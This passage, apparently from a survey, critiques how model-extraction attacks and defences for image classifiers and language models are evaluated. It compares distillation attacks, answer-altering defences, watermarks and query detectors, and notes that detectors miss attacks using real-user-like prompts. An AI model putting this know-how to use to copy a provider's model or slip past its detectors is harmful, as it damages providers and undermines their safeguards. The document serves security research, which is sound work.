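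Two attacks can be compared even if their query budgets differ, because a researcher can re-run either attack with more or fewer queries. Changing the attacker's knowledge is harder. For example, giving real images to an attack designed to work without any defeats its purpose.

Even attacks in the same setting can be hard to compare. No measure of success appears in all 47 papers. Some report transferability, the share of adversarial examples made for the student that also fool the target. Transferability depends heavily on how much the attacker may change each image, and that limit ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 in the 12 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues checked. Only 18 papers report whether the student was pre-trained. "Data-free" sometimes means that the attacker used no real images, and sometimes that the image generator was trained on real images but the student wasn't.

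The choice of task also makes comparison difficult. All but two of the papers used CIFAR-10 or one of two simple sets of small greyscale images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. One attack that queries the target with random noise works on MNIST classifiers but not on CIFAR-10 classifiers, so success on an easy task may not carry over to a harder one.

Researchers could make few comparisons if they compared only attacks from the same setting. They can make more by giving an older attack the newer one's resources, as Suya and colleagues did, but this requires adapting the older attack and running it again.

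Research on privacy has had the same problem. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading*, re-tested five defences against membership inference. Earlier evaluations had used weak attacks, averaged results over all records instead of measuring leakage for the most exposed ones, and left out well-tuned differentially private training as a baseline. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr found leakage about ten times higher than reported, and none of the five defences beat that baseline.

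### Nine defences against one simple attacker

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine defence settings for language models. The target, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general instructions. Each defence then altered the same stored answers, and a new copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on the result. The attacker sent each prompt once and used the answers as received, so Q = D = 10,000.

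The defences paraphrased the answers, replaced some with deliberately wrong ones, removed the reasoning, or cut answers to a maximum length. The first three columns of figures show the student's scores on MATH-500 (competition problems), HumanEval+ (programming) and MT-Bench (conversation, marked out of 10 by a language model). The last column shows how much of its own MATH-500 accuracy the target lost.

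| Defence | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Target's loss on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | About 0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 0% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 8% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 4% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 13% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 24% |
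| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 84% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 4% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that made a large difference, and only in mathematics. Wrong answers gradually lowered the conversation score, though the model that marked it was the same one the student started from. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. On HumanEval+, for example, the best and worst students differ by eight problems out of 164.

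Jiang concludes that most defences of this kind are ineffective even against the simplest attacker. But the student may have had little to gain from the target in mathematics. In their work on trace inversion, Zhang and colleagues measured 71.2% on the same test for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training, compared with 67.8% in Jiang's experiment after training on undefended answers. The two groups may have run the test differently. But if distillation didn't improve the student, a defence had no improvement to prevent, so a student score close to the undefended one doesn't show that the defence failed. Jiang's table of results doesn't include the student's score before training, which would show whether distillation helped.

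The one apparent success is also open to question. Jiang attributes it to the missing reasoning, but the target writes its complete answer before the defence removes anything, so a correct final result should stay correct. Yet the target's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, most likely because the removal step often damaged or deleted the result itself. The student may then have done badly because it trained on broken answers. A provider that removed the reasoning without damaging the results might get less protection but also harm its customers much less.

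Because the attacker was passive, these defences can offer at most the protection measured here against anyone with the same prompts and student. Jiang notes that a better attacker could check answers and discard the wrong ones, or train the student to produce its own reasoning from the final results.

### Six attacks on the same target

Liu and colleagues also varied the attack in their October 2026 benchmark, which covers six extraction attacks and ten defences, with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. They tested the attacks without defences on Llama-3.3-70B, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the student. Four of the attacks draw on a shared pool of prompts, most of which came from real chatbot users. Model Leeching puts prompts from the pool into templates, and QEDKS starts with three questions and generates the rest, including follow-ups to the target's answers.

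The next table shows the results for 1,000 queries. Accuracy is the average over six tests. Fidelity measures how similar the student's answers are to the target's on 3,000 other prompts, with 1 as a perfect match. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences in an answer that repeat an earlier one.

| Attack | What the student learns from | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
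| SeqKD | The target's answers as received | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Only the result extracted from each answer | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | The target's answers and the student's own attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | Pairs in which the target's answer is preferred to the student's | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| GAD | A network that tries to tell the two models' answers apart | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
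| QEDKS | Answers to generated questions and follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

The ranking depends on the measure. Model Leeching is within a tenth of a point of the best accuracy but has the lowest fidelity, because its student is never trained on the target's full answers. QEDKS has the highest fidelity but only the fourth-best accuracy. GAD has the lowest average accuracy but the highest score on GSM8K (86.05%), a set of school-level maths word problems. An attacker would therefore choose GAD to get a cheap model for arithmetic and QEDKS to get a close imitation.

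### One defence with three verdicts

To test defences, Liu and colleagues switched to a Qwen target with 72 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion. The three defences all make answers less useful for training: antidistillation sampling; Trace Rewriting, which rewrites each answer before release; and DOGe, which retrains a model's last layer. The table shows how each defence changed the student's accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the six attacks at 1,000 queries.

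| Defence | SeqKD | SODA | QEDKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | −0.8 | +0.6 | −3.5 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Trace Rewriting | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Antidistillation sampling clearly weakened QEDKS but had little effect on SeqKD or SODA. If a study had tested only one of these attacks, its verdict on the defence would have depended on which one it chose. Liu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the attacks use the model's answers differently. SODA, for example, turns them into preferences instead of imitating them directly.

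The amount of training is another possible explanation. The benchmark matches the number of queries but keeps each attack's own training settings. QEDKS uses a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times that of SeqKD and goes through the data twice instead of once. With 1,000 answers, the QEDKS student gets about 125 updates and the SeqKD student about 31. The SeqKD student may have changed too little for the altered answers to do much harm. Its fidelity was close to zero even without a defence. Training all the students equally long would help separate the two explanations.

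The benchmark also doesn't report how accurate the defended targets were, so it can't show whether any of these effects would justify the loss of accuracy for customers. These attackers didn't adapt to the defences either. Liu and colleagues did test two ways of rewriting answers before training, automatic paraphrasing and translation into French and back, but only against watermarks. Translation weakened one watermark's trace in the student but lowered the student's accuracy from 58.05% to 48.62%.

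The watermark tests show why a study needs an undefended student for comparison. The detector for a watermark called Radioactivity gave the QEDKS student a p-value of 2.54 × 10⁻⁸ and a student trained on unmarked answers 2.61 × 10⁻⁸, so the signal didn't come from the watermark. Without the second student, the first result would have looked like proof of copying, because chance alone should almost never produce such a strong signal.

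### Detectors and larger budgets

Verdicts on detectors also depended on the attack. MMD and SEAT flagged every batch of QEDKS queries, which were all derived from three questions. MMD flagged none of the SeqKD batches and SEAT flagged 5%. PRADA flagged 5% of the SeqKD batches and none of the QEDKS batches. The low rates for SeqKD are expected because its queries were mostly prompts written by real users, and a detector that uses only queries has little to distinguish them from legitimate traffic.

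These figures are rough. Each batch contained only 50 prompts, whereas MMD's original tests used windows of 1,500. The false-alarm rates come from four honest batches, so PRADA's 25% rate is one false alarm.

Larger budgets didn't reliably produce better students:

| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 10,000 queries | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
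| SeqKD | 60.70% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.159 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 56.30% | 0.337 | −0.009 |

The lower scores at 10,000 queries show only that these methods used the extra answers badly, since an attacker with that budget can always stop at 100. A provider would underestimate the threat if it treated the 10,000-query results as the best such an attacker could do.

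The scores for 100 queries may be weak evidence about extraction. SeqKD trains on at least 32 answers per update, so 100 answers give the student no more than four updates. The student's accuracy is probably still close to its accuracy before training, which Liu and colleagues don't report. Even the largest budget is far smaller than the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported. All the targets were open models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, and the results could differ for a commercial model that is much stronger than the student.

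### Five kinds of unfair comparison

The faults in these comparisons, and in several from earlier sections, fall into five types:

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal query budgets | Comparing an attack that makes 20 million queries with one that makes 100,000 | Show results for both over a range of budgets |
| Unequal data | Crediting a method of choosing queries when the attacker's images were unusually suitable | Add a student trained only on the attacker's own data |
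| A baseline without the same resources | ODS-RGF with four stand-ins against the Square Attack with none | Adapt the baseline to use them |
| Different measures of success | Judging Model Leeching by accuracy and QEDKS by fidelity | Report both measures for both attacks |
| A passive attacker | QUEEN holding a CIFAR-10 student to 10%, when an adaptive attacker reached 84% | Take the best result from several attacks |

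Testing only a passive attacker can only make a defence look stronger than it is, because an adaptive attacker can also choose to train on the answers as received. The other faults can bias the comparison in either direction. Unequal budgets, for instance, make a defence look better if it was tested against the attacker with the smaller budget.

### Two defences that change places

An invented example shows how a difference in budget can reverse the ranking of two defences. An attacker has 5,000 mathematics problems with known answers, and so can recognise a spoiled answer. A random defence spoils each reply with 50% probability, independently of earlier replies. A fixed defence spoils the answers to 30% of the problems and returns the same spoiled answer whenever one of those problems is repeated.

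The attacker repeats a problem only if the answer was spoiled, and trains on the good answers. If the budget allows up to k attempts at each problem, the random defence lets through an average of 5,000 × (1 − 0.5^k) good answers. The fixed defence lets through 3,500, whatever the value of k.

| Query budget | Attempts per problem | Good answers, random defence | Good answers, fixed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
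| Q = D | 1 | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| Q = 2D | Up to 2 | 3,750 | 3,500 |
| Q = 4D | Up to 4 | 4,688 | 3,500 |

If more good answers make a better student, the random defence is stronger at Q = D and the fixed defence is stronger at Q = 4D, so two laboratories could publish opposite rankings without either making a mistake. If both described the attacker only as having "5,000 prompts", readers couldn't tell why the rankings differed.

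The student's accuracy also doesn't measure what customers lose. An honest customer gets a good answer after two attempts on average with the random defence, but with the fixed defence they never get one for 30% of the problems, however many times they try.

### What a comparable study has to state

Oliynyk and colleagues give detailed advice on reporting extraction attacks, and the other papers add to it. Taken together with the problems above, their advice suggests that a study should state:

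- the attacker's goal, with the student's accuracy and fidelity and the target's own accuracy on the same test
- the query limit and the number of queries the attack actually needed, including any used to check the student during training
- the source of the attacker's inputs, their overlap with the target's training and test data, and how many come with known answers
- everything the interface accepts and returns
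- the student's architecture, its pre-training, and its scores before it saw any of the target's answers
- which resources each baseline received, and whether a simpler attack that ignores some of them does better
- the time and hardware used for local computation, and whether the results had stopped improving
- which adaptive attacks the researchers tried, including the ones that failed
- what the defence costs honest customers, and the number of cases behind any false-alarm rate.

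Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend testing attacks on real commercial services, despite the legal and ethical difficulties. But providers change their models without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat the test. An experiment on an open model is easier to check, but its results are less certain to apply to commercial ones.

### The cost of covering every case

One objection is that testing every threat model would take too much compute. Six of the ten defences in the October benchmark alter the target's answers. Testing each of them against all six attacks, at three budgets, with the answers unchanged, paraphrased or translated, would mean training 6 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 324 students, even with only one pair of models and no repeated runs. For the three defences meant to weaken the student, Liu and colleagues tested nine combinations.

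Researchers can skip many of these tests because the threat models are ordered. They can start with the strongest attacker they consider realistic, since a defence that stops this attacker also stops every weaker one. If the defence fails, they can look for where it begins to fail. For example, if it fails at Q = 16D, a test at Q = 4D shows whether to look above or below 4D next.

This shortcut works only if the tested attacker uses its resources well, and the results for Model Leeching show that a published attack may not. Researchers should therefore treat the best result at any smaller budget as achievable at the larger one. They still need separate tests for attackers who can't be ranked against each other, such as one with a prefill and another with log probabilities. A provider can skip the attackers that its interface rules out, as long as no cloud platform or reseller offers the access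 those attackers need.
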